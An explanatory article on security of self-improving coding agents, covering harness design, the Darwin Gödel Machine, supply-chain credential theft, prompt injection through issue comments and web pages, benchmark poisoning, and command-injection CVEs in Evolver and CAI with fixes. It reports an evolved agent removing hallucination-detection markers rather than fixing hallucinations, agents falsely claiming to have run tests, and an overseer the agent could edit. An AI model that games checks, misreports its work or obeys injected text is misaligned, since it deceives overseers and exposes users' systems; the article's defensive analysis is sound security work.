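# Self-improving coding agents as attack targets: how command execution exposes agent platforms, and how sandboxing and least privilege limit the damage

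## What is a self-improving coding agent, and what does it run on a computer?

A coding agent is software that does programming work on a computer. It reads and edits a project's files, runs tests and responds to the results. Every coding agent has two parts, a large language model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and it chooses what to do next. The harness is an ordinary program that gives the model its text, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. The model can change files and run commands only through the harness. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are two examples of coding agents.

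A self-improving coding agent also changes its own code, prompts, tools or stored skills, and keeps the changes for later tasks. All coding agents revise their work, so *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes self-improving agents by what they change. An agent that repairs a failing patch has changed the task's code, but one that stores a rule drawn from the failure and applies it the next week has changed itself. The survey also requires the stored change to make the agent better. That condition hardly matters for security, because a change that makes the agent worse or serves someone else persists just as well.

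### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". The harness sends the model a long text containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the developer's request, in that order. The model usually responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness runs the corresponding program, appends its output to the text, and sends everything back to the model. The text now includes the error messages, and the model may next call a tool to open a source file. This cycle repeats until the model replies in prose without a tool call.

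Anthropic's product documentation, *How Claude Code works*, lists six steps for this same request: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Codex has the same structure. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies.

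The interface between a model and a computer can be very simple. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the first version of their self-improving agent just two tools, a file editor and "bash". The bash tool takes one argument, a string of text described to the model as the command to run. The harness passes whatever the model writes there to a shell.

### What a command inherits

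A shell is a program that reads a line of text as one or more commands and runs them. Bash is the most familiar one on Linux. For each program the shell starts, the operating system creates a process, which is a running copy of the program with its own memory. Each process belongs to a user account, and that account determines which files the process may read or change.

A process normally runs under the same user account as the process that started it. If a developer starts the harness, the harness runs as that developer, and so do the shell it opens, the test runner the shell starts and anything the test runner starts. Each of them gets the developer's permissions by default. As Anthropic tells its users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Codex CLI also runs on the user's own machine, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains.

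Each process also passes its environment variables, which are named pieces of text, to the processes it starts. Many hold harmless settings, such as the display language, but developers also use them for secrets. Following the setup instructions in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository, the user adds two API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid account with OpenAI or Anthropic, to the shell's start-up file. From then on, every program the user starts from a new shell receives a copy of both keys, unless something in between removes them. This is ordinary practice, and it means that a test script can find a key without breaking into anything.

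The operating system cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the model wrote, because both come from the same account. Any distinction has to come from the harness, which can ask for approval before running a command, or from a sandbox, a boundary outside the agent that limits what its commands can reach.

Agents often use the shell to run old programs. They find files by name with find, search inside them with grep, and inspect or record changes with git, the program in which most software projects keep their history. Harness developers could write their own replacements, and for frequent operations such as editing they often do. But the existing programs are already on the machine, they are fast, and decades of use have helped developers find and fix many of their bugs. They also print plain text, which models take as input, and training data contains countless examples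 of their use. A replacement for git would also have to match every detail of its storage format or risk damaging the project. The editor built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues could show only whole files, so in the description of the bash tool they advised the model to print a range of lines with sed, a Unix text utility from the 1970s. But a harness that calls these programs also takes on all their options, some of which write files or start other programs.

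A coding agent sends the model the developer's request in the same stream of text as file contents, command output, error messages and search results, whoever wrote them. In prompt injection, somebody plants text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from information.

### Three things people call self-improvement

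The most literal kind of self-improving coding agent rewrites its own harness, the program around its language model. The harness is a code repository like any other, so the agent can open it, add a tool or alter a prompt, and run the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, as do the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), and the systems that *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on top of the Darwin Gödel Machine. All of them change the harness and leave the language model as it is.

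Other agents don't change their own program but write down reusable skills or rules. Claude Code does a mild form of this. It saves notes on what it learned while working, and at the start of each session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever limit comes first. EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026) does this more systematically. It scans an agent's logs for errors and recurring patterns, picks a matching stored strategy (called a "Gene" or a "Capsule"), and prints a prompt that guides the agent's next change. EvoMap calls the tool "a prompt generator, not a code patcher", but a Gene can also contain validation commands, which Evolver runs, so a stored skill can be executable too. A filter allows only commands that begin with node, npm or npx, all of which are made to run JavaScript programs. By default, an Evolver installation that connects to EvoMap's network also fetches validation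 commands proposed by other participants and runs them in a sandbox. Hermes Agent seems to belong in this group, but the evidence is one-sided because it comes from EvoMap, which complains that Hermes Agent's memory and skill design strikingly resembles Evolver's and gives no credit.

In the third practice, the developers of a coding agent use it to write its next release. This is so ordinary that few people would call it self-improvement. Someone assigns a task, the agent edits the product's own repository, a colleague reviews the change, and a build pipeline (the automated jobs that test, package and publish software) releases it. Human involvement makes this loop slow, but the code the agent writes still affects what its next version can do, and that version runs on every customer's machine instead of in one laboratory. The subtitle of *Ouroboros* (2026), "A Self-Developing Frontier Coding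 Agent with Reviewed Core Evolution", suggests that harness rewriting can also be combined with human review.

These practices differ in how far a single change reaches. Zhou and colleagues order the parts that can be changed by depth, from assets such as memory and skills, through the harness, to the model's parameters. A deeper change can influence more later decisions and is harder to trace or undo. They find that practical products mostly limit changes to assets that a person can inspect and harnesses that a person can edit.

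### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead run each changed agent on a benchmark and look at its score. "Darwin" refers to the system's archive of earlier agents, any of which can later become the parent of a new one.

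They used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real issues from Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with hidden tests that check each fix. They used a subset of tasks that human annotators had confirmed were solvable. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks ask for a solution from scratch in a single file.

1. An agent works through benchmark tasks. For each one it receives a repository and a problem statement and produces a patch. The system keeps the transcript and the results of the hidden tests.
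2. The system draws a parent from the archive, with a bias towards agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the parent. For SWE-bench it receives the agent's source code, the transcript of a failed task, the patch and the hidden tests, and it has to name one improvement that would help on any repository.
4. The same model writes the proposal up as a GitHub issue, much as one engineer would for another.
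5. The parent implements the proposal. It treats the issue as a programming task whose repository happens to be its own, and the edited code becomes a child agent.
6. The system scores the child in stages. Ten tasks show whether it can still edit code at all, and fifty more give a rough estimate. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive faces another 140.
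7. A child that compiles and can still edit a codebase joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The system discards the others.

The draw in step 2 decides whose code gets to reproduce. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children receives the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5. One at 20% with no children has about 0.05, and the agent at 50% falls to the same weight once it has nine children. So the search keeps returning to mediocre agents, and that is deliberate: the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents. The rule also means that a harmful change which leaves the agent able to edit code can stay in the archive as a possible ancestor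 for the rest of the run.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The gains came from changes such as viewing files by line range, replacing a single string instead of overwriting the whole file, and rejecting patches that were empty or touched only test files. OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent at the time, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the loop had roughly matched published hand-made harnesses.

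Two comparisons support the claim that self-modification contributed to the gains. When the original agent made every change, instead of its improved descendants, progress tapered off early. Without an archive, each version could build only on the latest one, so a single bad change held back everything after it. The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is less consistent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the evolved SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the same swap gave 36.8% for the evolved agent and 35.6% for the starting agent, a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise.

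The loop also selected only for the benchmark score. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to reduce hallucination, such as an agent falsely claiming to have run the unit tests. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, the system sometimes removed the markers used to detect hallucinations without fixing the hallucinations themselves.

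### Simpler and later designs

Robeyns and colleagues had published SICA a month earlier with a simpler rule, under which the best agent so far makes the next change. Agents are ranked by benchmark score, which counts for half, and by running time and cost, which count for a quarter each. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The upward trend is believable, but the exact final score is unreliable. The sample was only 50 tasks, so each counts for two points, and the score had dropped to 27% one iteration before the peak. SICA also has an overseer, a second model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default and can cancel its work, but the overseer is part of the codebase the agent may edit.

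Later designs let the agent change more of its own machinery. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wrote the diagnosis procedure by hand, and the agent could not alter it. Hyperagents makes that procedure editable, so an agent can also revise how it looks for improvements. On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the older system's. The benefit appeared outside programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvement procedures that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to build graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.63, while the original procedure made no progress. The agents had written tools for themselves, including a performance tracker and a persistent memory. According to the paper, none of this establishes self-accelerating improvement.

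The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two other branches. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-agent drops the separate search phase and alters its own tools while it works on a task, so there is no time to test the new version before it is used.

In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agent still could not change the rules for choosing parents and scoring children, partly for safety. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report preliminary trials in which the agent changes the rule for choosing parents, and the bibliography of *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) lists a "Red Queen Gödel Machine" that evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

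Almost every step of such a loop executes code that a model wrote. A benchmark run executes the agent's commands and then tests its patch. The implementation step executes more commands inside the agent's own repository. Once a child becomes a parent, the harness that starts these processes is also partly the work of a model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis and the bookkeeping run on fixed code, but the diagnosis uses transcripts that partly come from the executed code. A poisoned benchmark, which is a set of test tasks built to teach a harmful habit, would enter the loop through those transcripts.

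The README of the *Darwin Gödel Machine* repository warns that running it means "executing untrusted, model-generated code", which is unlikely to be overtly malicious but "may still behave destructively". The Hyperagents repository carries the same warning. Both teams ran their experiments in sandboxes with time limits, and the Hyperagents team also cut off general network access. The warning covers harm from a model that makes mistakes or has learned the wrong goal, but not from an outsider who wants the code to misbehave.

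## Why is a self-improving coding agent worth attacking?

An attacker who takes control of a coding agent can use whatever the agent's processes can reach. On most machines the quickest gain is credentials, which include passwords and the API keys and tokens that work like passwords for anyone who holds them. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two altered releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the hidden code ran whenever Python started. It collected environment variables whose names suggested a secret and read the environments of up to 300 other processes.

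The code also requested new access tokens from cloud services, although nobody has confirmed that any service issued them. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argued that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored passwords afterwards is not enough. The same applies to an agent that runs on a build system. Thieves also look for the keys to AI tools. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, now searches 469 locations for credentials, and The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) lists AI-tool configurations among them. These keys are worth money because a thief can charge computing to the same account that funds a $22,000 Darwin Gödel Machine run.

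Many agents can also change code that other people install. If an attacker steals the token an agent uses to publish a package, everyone who installs the next release runs the attacker's code. Microsoft's package had about 190,000 downloads a month. Attackers can spread through access to repositories in a similar way, as one did in November 2026 in a campaign that the security firm Aikido named wfx-loot. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to open pull requests (proposed changes) in 61,764 repositories. Of those requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the hijacked account did not own but could write to. The malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent secrets to the attacker.

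The agent's own source code is also valuable to an attacker, who can read it to find flaws or change it to affect every later version. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code, so its working folder and the product's source code largely overlap.

An attacker can also exploit the evaluation suite, the set of tests that decides which version of an agent counts as better. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, gave three self-improving agents test tasks that they could pass only by writing insecure code. In some runs, later versions of the agents wrote the same insecure code for ordinary tasks. The attacker needs no access to the agent and only has to publish a benchmark that the victim uses. But the method did not work with every flaw or every model. On the Darwin Gödel Machine, it worked only after the researchers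 altered one of the system's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done.

Some agents have access to a great deal of computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineer giving Claude access to a cluster to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. An attacker with that access could mine cryptocurrency or run language models at someone else's expense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a research prototype of a worm that runs a freely downloadable language model on the graphics processors of infected machines and uses it to plan attacks on other machines. The worm doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no company can stop it by closing an account.

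Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably the most valuable thing an AI laboratory owns, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that made it. But they are hard to reach through a coding agent, because the model normally runs on someone else's servers, where an attacker who takes over the harness can use it but not copy it. Unpublished research is much easier to reach, since an agent that runs experiments needs their code and results.

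### How much work passes through agents

AI laboratories publish figures on how much of their code their models write, all of them self-reported. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. In November, Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the figure for September was over 90%, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The filing is a somewhat firmer source than a blog post because a company risks legal liability for false statements in it.

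Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* also reports that human developers review this code.

Research is harder to count than code. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale, which Anthropic borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

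Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, and Google's and Anthropic's may not measure the same thing. The upward trend is easier to believe because both companies report a steep rise.

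### Why volume matters for security

More code gives an attacker more places to hide a harmful change and leaves reviewers less time to find one. If a team's review hours grow by a factor of h and its code by a factor of v, the review time per line changes by a factor of h/v.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing 100 lines of code, or 36 seconds a line. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which would cut that to 4.5 seconds a line. An engineer who no longer writes code can spend more time reading it, and four hours of review would allow 18 seconds a line. But the filing that Rai reports on puts the average daily volume per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level, which leaves about three seconds a line even with four hours of review. The two multiples may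 not count exactly the same thing, and lines of code are a crude measure of work, but Anthropic itself names human code review as a new bottleneck.

Employees' attention is scarce in other ways too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports, citing Anthropic's study of its workforce, that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company in that position has a strong incentive to ask for fewer approvals or to let people give them faster.

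Automated checks fill part of the gap. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge, and the company estimates that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were accidental, though, and a saboteur would try to make a flaw look like sensible code. A second system monitors what agents do. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which, according to Mint, about 50 reach a person. The filters may be working well, but a person will probably never see an attack that looks routine to them.

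### Four targets compared

The comparison below is qualitative. Reach is how many people or systems a successful attack can affect, privilege is what the attacker can read or change, and persistence is how long the effect lasts if the attacker does not return.

| Target | Reach | Privilege | Persistence | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | One user, and anyone who acts on the answers | Text only | Usually ends with the conversation | Very low: some misleading text |
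| Developer's laptop | Every project and service the developer can sign in to | The developer's whole account | Until someone cleans the machine; stolen keys can last longer | Low to moderate: the developer has to install or open something harmful |
| Build server | Everyone who installs what it publishes | Publishing tokens and cloud accounts | Often short on the server itself, longer in the accounts it can change | Moderate: a stolen account or a poisoned package |
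| Self-improving coding agent | From one research machine to every customer of a product | The same as the laptop or server it runs on, unless a sandbox narrows it | Can carry over into later tasks and versions | Possibly just planted text or test tasks, with an uncertain result |

A self-improving coding agent stands out as a target because it is easy to break into and a compromise can persist. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that persistence is the main difference between ordinary and self-improving agents, because resetting an ordinary agent clears a compromise, while a self-improving agent may have stored it in its memory, tools or code. Self-improvement doesn't give an agent extra privileges, though, so a badly configured build server can be more dangerous.

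Their claim that every part of a self-improving agent can change, including the parts that check for attacks, is too strong for some of the systems built so far. If it were true, a defender would have nothing fixed to rely on, but the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, still selects and scores its agents with fixed code. Persistence is not unique to agents either. The wfx-loot attacker added sign-in rights to victims' Microsoft cloud accounts, and those rights keep working after the victims have replaced every token.

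### Thieves, spies and saboteurs

The clearest evidence comes from thieves seeking money. *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how TeamPCP, a group tracked by the security firm Wiz, compromised the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, a program that connects software to language models. In each case, someone used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud accounts. Thoughtworks says attackers make money from such access by selling stolen code, extorting victims, partnering with ransomware gangs and mining cryptocurrency.

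An attack on Tensorlake, a cloud platform for running AI agents in isolation, also looks like theft for profit. On 8 October 2026, researchers found the Shai-Hulud worm in the package that developers install to use the platform. The stolen data reportedly included tokens, configuration files for AI development tools, and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026).

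Spies are harder to identify from public reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon linked a North Korean group to a surge of attacks on open-source packages. The motive is unclear, because North Korean groups steal both money and secrets, and a stolen repository token is equally useful for either. Spies also try to go unnoticed, and a laboratory that finds one may prefer not to announce it. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone has tried to copy a laboratory's research through its agents.

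A saboteur wants the product itself to go wrong, for example by having the agent write insecure code or a test suite approve a bad version. The evidence for this comes from experiments such as Roesner and Kohno's, which show that the attack is possible but not that anyone has used it. Some real malware is destructive in a cruder way. The code in the Tensorlake package could erase the victim's home folder if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. That threat protects the theft by making victims hesitate to revoke the token, but it doesn't corrupt the agent's work.

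### What have real attackers gone after?

The published accounts of the attacks described above don't mention any attempt to alter benchmarks, stored skills or the rules by which an agent selects its next version, though some attackers should have tried this if self-improvement itself attracted them. The altered Agent Framework releases collected credentials while the toolkit went on working normally. Aikido believes the wfx-loot attacker was after the secrets in build pipelines. TeamPCP used stolen credentials to get into cloud accounts. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the Shai-Hulud worm uses stolen publishing rights to put itself into more packages. Clinejection, an attack on the coding agent Cline, also ended in package publishing.

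The Tensorlake case is especially telling because the malware ran outside the sandboxes that the platform provides to contain AI agents. It ran when a developer or a build server installed the package, before any agent had started, so an attacker who wanted only keys did not need to interact with an agent.

A malicious version of the Claude Code extension came closer to the agent itself. It was available in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, for around 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and may have affected up to 5,000 users. Thoughtworks reports that it gathered information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor for remote access. But attackers could have done the same through any popular developer tool.

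Coding agents are high-value targets today mainly because they have access to credentials and publishing rights. Thieves can sell a stolen key whether or not the agent rewrites itself, so self-improvement makes the agent little more valuable to them. The systems that rewrite their whole harness are also mostly research projects, with few users to infect. For anyone running such an agent now, the most likely loss is ordinary secrets.

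The published record, however, is biased toward attacks that use malware. Security firms constantly scan package registries for malicious code, and one found the Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after it appeared. A poisoned benchmark may contain no malware, so the same scanners could easily miss it, and the damage might surface months later as an apparently accidental bug in code the agent wrote. Scanners do catch the malware thieves use, so the absence of known cases is decent evidence that thieves have not targeted these agents, but it is weak evidence that saboteurs have not.

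The saboteur's potential gain is also growing. A stolen token may expire within the hour, while a harmful change to an agent's behavior could affect everything it writes until someone notices. At a company where an agent writes most of the code and each version helps to build the next, such a change could be worth far more than any single credential. An attacker would still need a reliable way to make the change, which Roesner and Kohno did not find.

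## How does text an agent reads become a command on the host?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug discussed on a project's public GitHub issue page. Anyone with an account can comment there, and a stranger has posted a harmful command, claiming it fixes the bug. Five things have to happen before that command runs on the developer's machine, and a defender can intervene at each of them.

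1. **An outsider writes text.** A private repository limits who can do this. An open-source project depends on comments and patches from strangers, and outsiders' words also arrive in error messages, log files and the documentation of downloaded packages.
2. **The agent reads the text.** The harness could hold back comments from people the developer has no reason to trust. It would have to do so in ordinary code, before the model receives anything.
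3. **The model issues a tool call.** The model could leave the stranger's command alone. Developers train models to do this, and a harness can also ask a person first, but both safeguards rely on a judgement that may be wrong.
4. **The harness builds a command.** If the tool does one narrow job, such as counting the words in a file, a programmer can write it so that no file name makes it do anything else. A tool that runs whatever line the model writes can't have this protection.
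5. **The operating system starts a process.** The process gets the harness's permissions unless somebody has arranged otherwise. A sandbox or a restricted account doesn't prevent the command from running, but it limits what the command can reach.

Outside text can also become a command without any model choosing to run it. Two flaws in Evolver, the tool that turns an agent's logs into prompts for its next change, allowed this, so even a perfectly cautious model would not have helped.

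### How a file name turns into syntax

The Unix program wc counts the lines, words and characters in a file. A harness could offer it to the model as a tool by joining "wc" and the file name with a space and passing the result to a shell. This works for notes.txt, but if the file is called "meeting notes.txt", the shell splits the name at the space and wc looks for two files, "meeting" and "notes.txt".

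A file called "R&D.txt" causes a stranger error. The shell treats the ampersand as the end of a command, so it starts wc on a file called "R" and then tries to run a program called "D.txt". If the file is called "-l", wc treats the name as the option for counting only lines, because it starts with a dash, and doesn't look for a file.

These names are harmless, but they show how data can turn into syntax, the part of a line that tells the computer how to read the rest. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues such mistakes in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *CWE-78* defines command injection as building an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change the command. "R&D.txt" is an example, because part of the name became a second command.

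The space and the dash are examples of argument injection, which MITRE describes in *CWE-88*. The shell still starts the program the developer chose, but the input adds arguments or options the developer did not intend. The harm depends on what the program's options can do, and wc's options can do very little.

Code injection (CWE-94) is the same mistake in a programming language. MITRE defines it as building code from outside input without neutralising elements that could change the code's syntax or behaviour. For example, a harness might generate a line of Python by pasting a file name between single quotation marks. If the file is named "Anna's notes.txt", the apostrophe ends the string early, and Python tries to interpret the rest of the name as code.

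Fixing one of these weaknesses may leave another open. In an example from MITRE, a programmer wants to list a single file and accepts only names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This check blocks every character that could start a second command. But it still accepts a name that begins with a hyphen, and the right letters after the hyphen make the program list the whole folder and everything below it.

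### Safe construction

The most reliable fix is to avoid building a command line at all. Most programming languages have a function that starts a program directly and takes its arguments as a list of separate strings. The operating system passes each string to the program unchanged, so a space in a file name stays part of the name. If no shell is involved, an ampersand has no special meaning. MITRE rates this approach's effectiveness as high.

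A list doesn't solve the leading dash problem, because the program itself parses its options. Many Unix programs accept a double dash to mark the end of the options. The table shows what happens to the four file names under each method.

| File name | One string, given to a shell | A list, with no shell | A list with an end-of-options mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | wc reads the file | wc reads the file | wc reads the file |
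| meeting notes.txt | wc looks for two files | wc reads the file | wc reads the file |
| R&D.txt | The shell tries to run "D.txt" | wc reads the file | wc reads the file |
| -l | wc takes the name as an option | wc takes the name as an option | wc reads the file |

The double dash doesn't work with every program. The manual for GNU find, a file-searching program, warns that the double dash doesn't really protect it, because of how find decides where its list of folders ends. A harness can instead put "./", which means the current folder, in front of a relative path so that the path no longer starts with a dash.

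The harness should also check that each value has the expected type. If a tool takes a line count, the harness can convert the text to a number, check its range and build the argument from that number, so that no other part of the original text reaches the command. File names are harder to check because they can contain almost any character, but the harness can check that the path leads to an existing file inside the project.

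Some programmers keep the shell and escape the input, adding marks that make the shell treat special characters as plain text. MITRE considers correct escaping more effective against command injection than filtering the input. But the programmer has to follow the escaping rules of the program that will read the text, and it is easy to follow the wrong ones.

### Evolver's unsafe request

Evolver had this problem in a function named _extractLLM, which sends a summary of recent text to EvoMap's server, the Hub. The function joined the server's address, an access secret and the text into one command for curl, a command-line program for making web requests, then passed it to a Node.js function that gives it to a shell. Special characters in the text could make the shell run further commands, according to *CVE-2026-42076 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).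 A CVE number is the public identifier of a known flaw.

The text came from user snippets and session transcripts, according to GCVE's *GHSA-J5W5-568X-RQ53* (2026), a copy of the GitHub advisory. An agent's transcript can contain whatever the agent has read, so it could plausibly have included a stranger's comment. The advisory itself mentions compromised log files as a route.

Evolver's programmers had tried to escape the text by converting it to JSON, a common format for structured data. The conversion puts the text in double quotation marks and escapes any quotation marks inside. This works for a program that reads JSON, but a shell still acts on some special characters inside double quotation marks. The injected command ran with the permissions of the Node.js process while Evolver was still trying to send its request.

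The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Its subscore for ease of attack is 3.9 because it is rated as exploitable over a network without an account or any action by the user. The subscore for damage is 5.9, based on the attacker gaining full control over data and service.

That score describes a bad case and is a poor guide to how likely it is. Someone who runs Evolver only on private projects, with no outside text in the logs, faces much less risk. *Command Injection Affecting @evomap/evolver package, versions &lt;1.69.1* (2026), from the security company Snyk, gives the flaw an EPSS score of 0.55%, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. Snyk lists a published demonstration of the attack but no known use of it.

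Sources differ on which release contains the fix, but 1.69.3 is the safer number to use. NVD and the GitHub advisory both give 1.69.3, while Snyk recommends 1.69.1 or later. OSV's *CVE-2026-42076* (2026) lists 1.69.1 as still vulnerable, but this is weak confirmation because OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, generates the entry from the official CVE record.

Evolver could have sent the web request with Node.js's own functions instead of curl. MITRE recommends using such library functions rather than outside programs where possible. The programmers could also have kept curl but started it without a shell and passed the text through standard input, the channel through which a running program receives data.

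### A sandbox function that installed packages

Evolver's other advisory concerns a function named runInSandbox. An attacker who controlled the Hub could run any code on every machine that fetched tasks from it, even though the function has most of the protections needed to fix the previous flaw. It rejects shell special characters and passes the arguments as a list without starting a shell. It accepts only node, npm and npx, and for node it also blocks several dangerous options.

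The weakness lay in the choice of programs. When npm installs a package, it normally runs any scripts the package's author included, and npx downloads a package and runs a program from it. Both are documented features. OSV's *GHSA-jxh8-jh77-xh6g* (2026) explains that a well-formed request to install a package was therefore enough to run the package author's code, with no special characters for a shell to misinterpret.

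Evolver fetched its validation commands from the Hub every 60 seconds by default. It signed its requests but did not check the replies for a signature, so someone who intercepted the traffic could also have sent commands. The need to intercept traffic lowers the severity score to 8.1. A comment in the source code shows that the programmers had considered a compromised Hub and believed the list of permitted programs would protect against it.

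Despite its name, runInSandbox also did not fully isolate the commands it ran. It gave each command a new working folder and hid the usual location of the user's settings and keys, but the command could still open network connections and read any file that Evolver could read. In the advisory's test, a package's installation script wrote a file outside the working folder, and runInSandbox reported success because npm had finished without an error.

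GitHub classified this flaw as CWE-78, although no shell splits the input into separate commands. The flaw fits a second form in MITRE's definition, where outside input selects the entire command and the programmer has not foreseen how an attacker could supply that input. The bash tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine also fits this form, because an outsider can influence its commands through what the model reads.

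The fix is in version 1.70.0-beta.5, so neither of the version numbers in dispute for the curl flaw includes it. Evolver began fetching validation commands by default in version 1.69.0. A user who updated from 1.68 to 1.69.3 to fix the curl flaw would therefore have started running the Hub's commands, unless they turned the feature off.

The advisory recommends removing npm and npx from the list, checking signatures on the Hub's replies and running the commands in real isolation. Removing the two programs closes this route, but node can still run code. Signatures would confirm that a task came from the Hub, but if an attacker had taken over the Hub, only isolation would limit the damage.

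### CAI and tools that accept too much

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is a framework from Alias Robotics for building agents that do security work. Its find_file tool took a path and extra options from the model as text, joined them to the word "find", and passed the result to a shell. According to GCVE's *GHSA-JFPC-WJ3M-QW2M* (2026), an attacker could hide instructions in a web page that led an agent reading it to call the tool with harmful options. CAI counted find as a safe program and ran it without asking the user.

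This tool's shell allowed command injection through either piece of text. Removing the shell would have fixed that, but the free-text field for options would still have allowed argument injection, because one of find's options starts another program. The safer design gives the model separate fields for what a search needs, such as a name pattern, a file type and a maximum depth, and has the harness write the options itself.

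GCVE (2026) lists a severity score of 9.7 for this flaw, CVE-2026-25130, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-25130* (2026) lists 9.6 from identical ratings. The standard formula produces 9.6, and the difference has no practical effect.

Versions up to 0.5.10 are vulnerable. When the developers published the advisory in January 2026, they had fixed the source code but not the package that users install, so the fix did not yet protect those users. In late June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-303* still listed no fixed release.

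A tool that runs code written by the model is even more exposed, because the harness has no fixed command to protect. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes PandasAI, a library that answers questions about data tables by having a model write Python and then running it. The library filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's security team bypassed the filter. The maintainers released a patch in July 2024, but in November the team demonstrated that other bypasses still worked.

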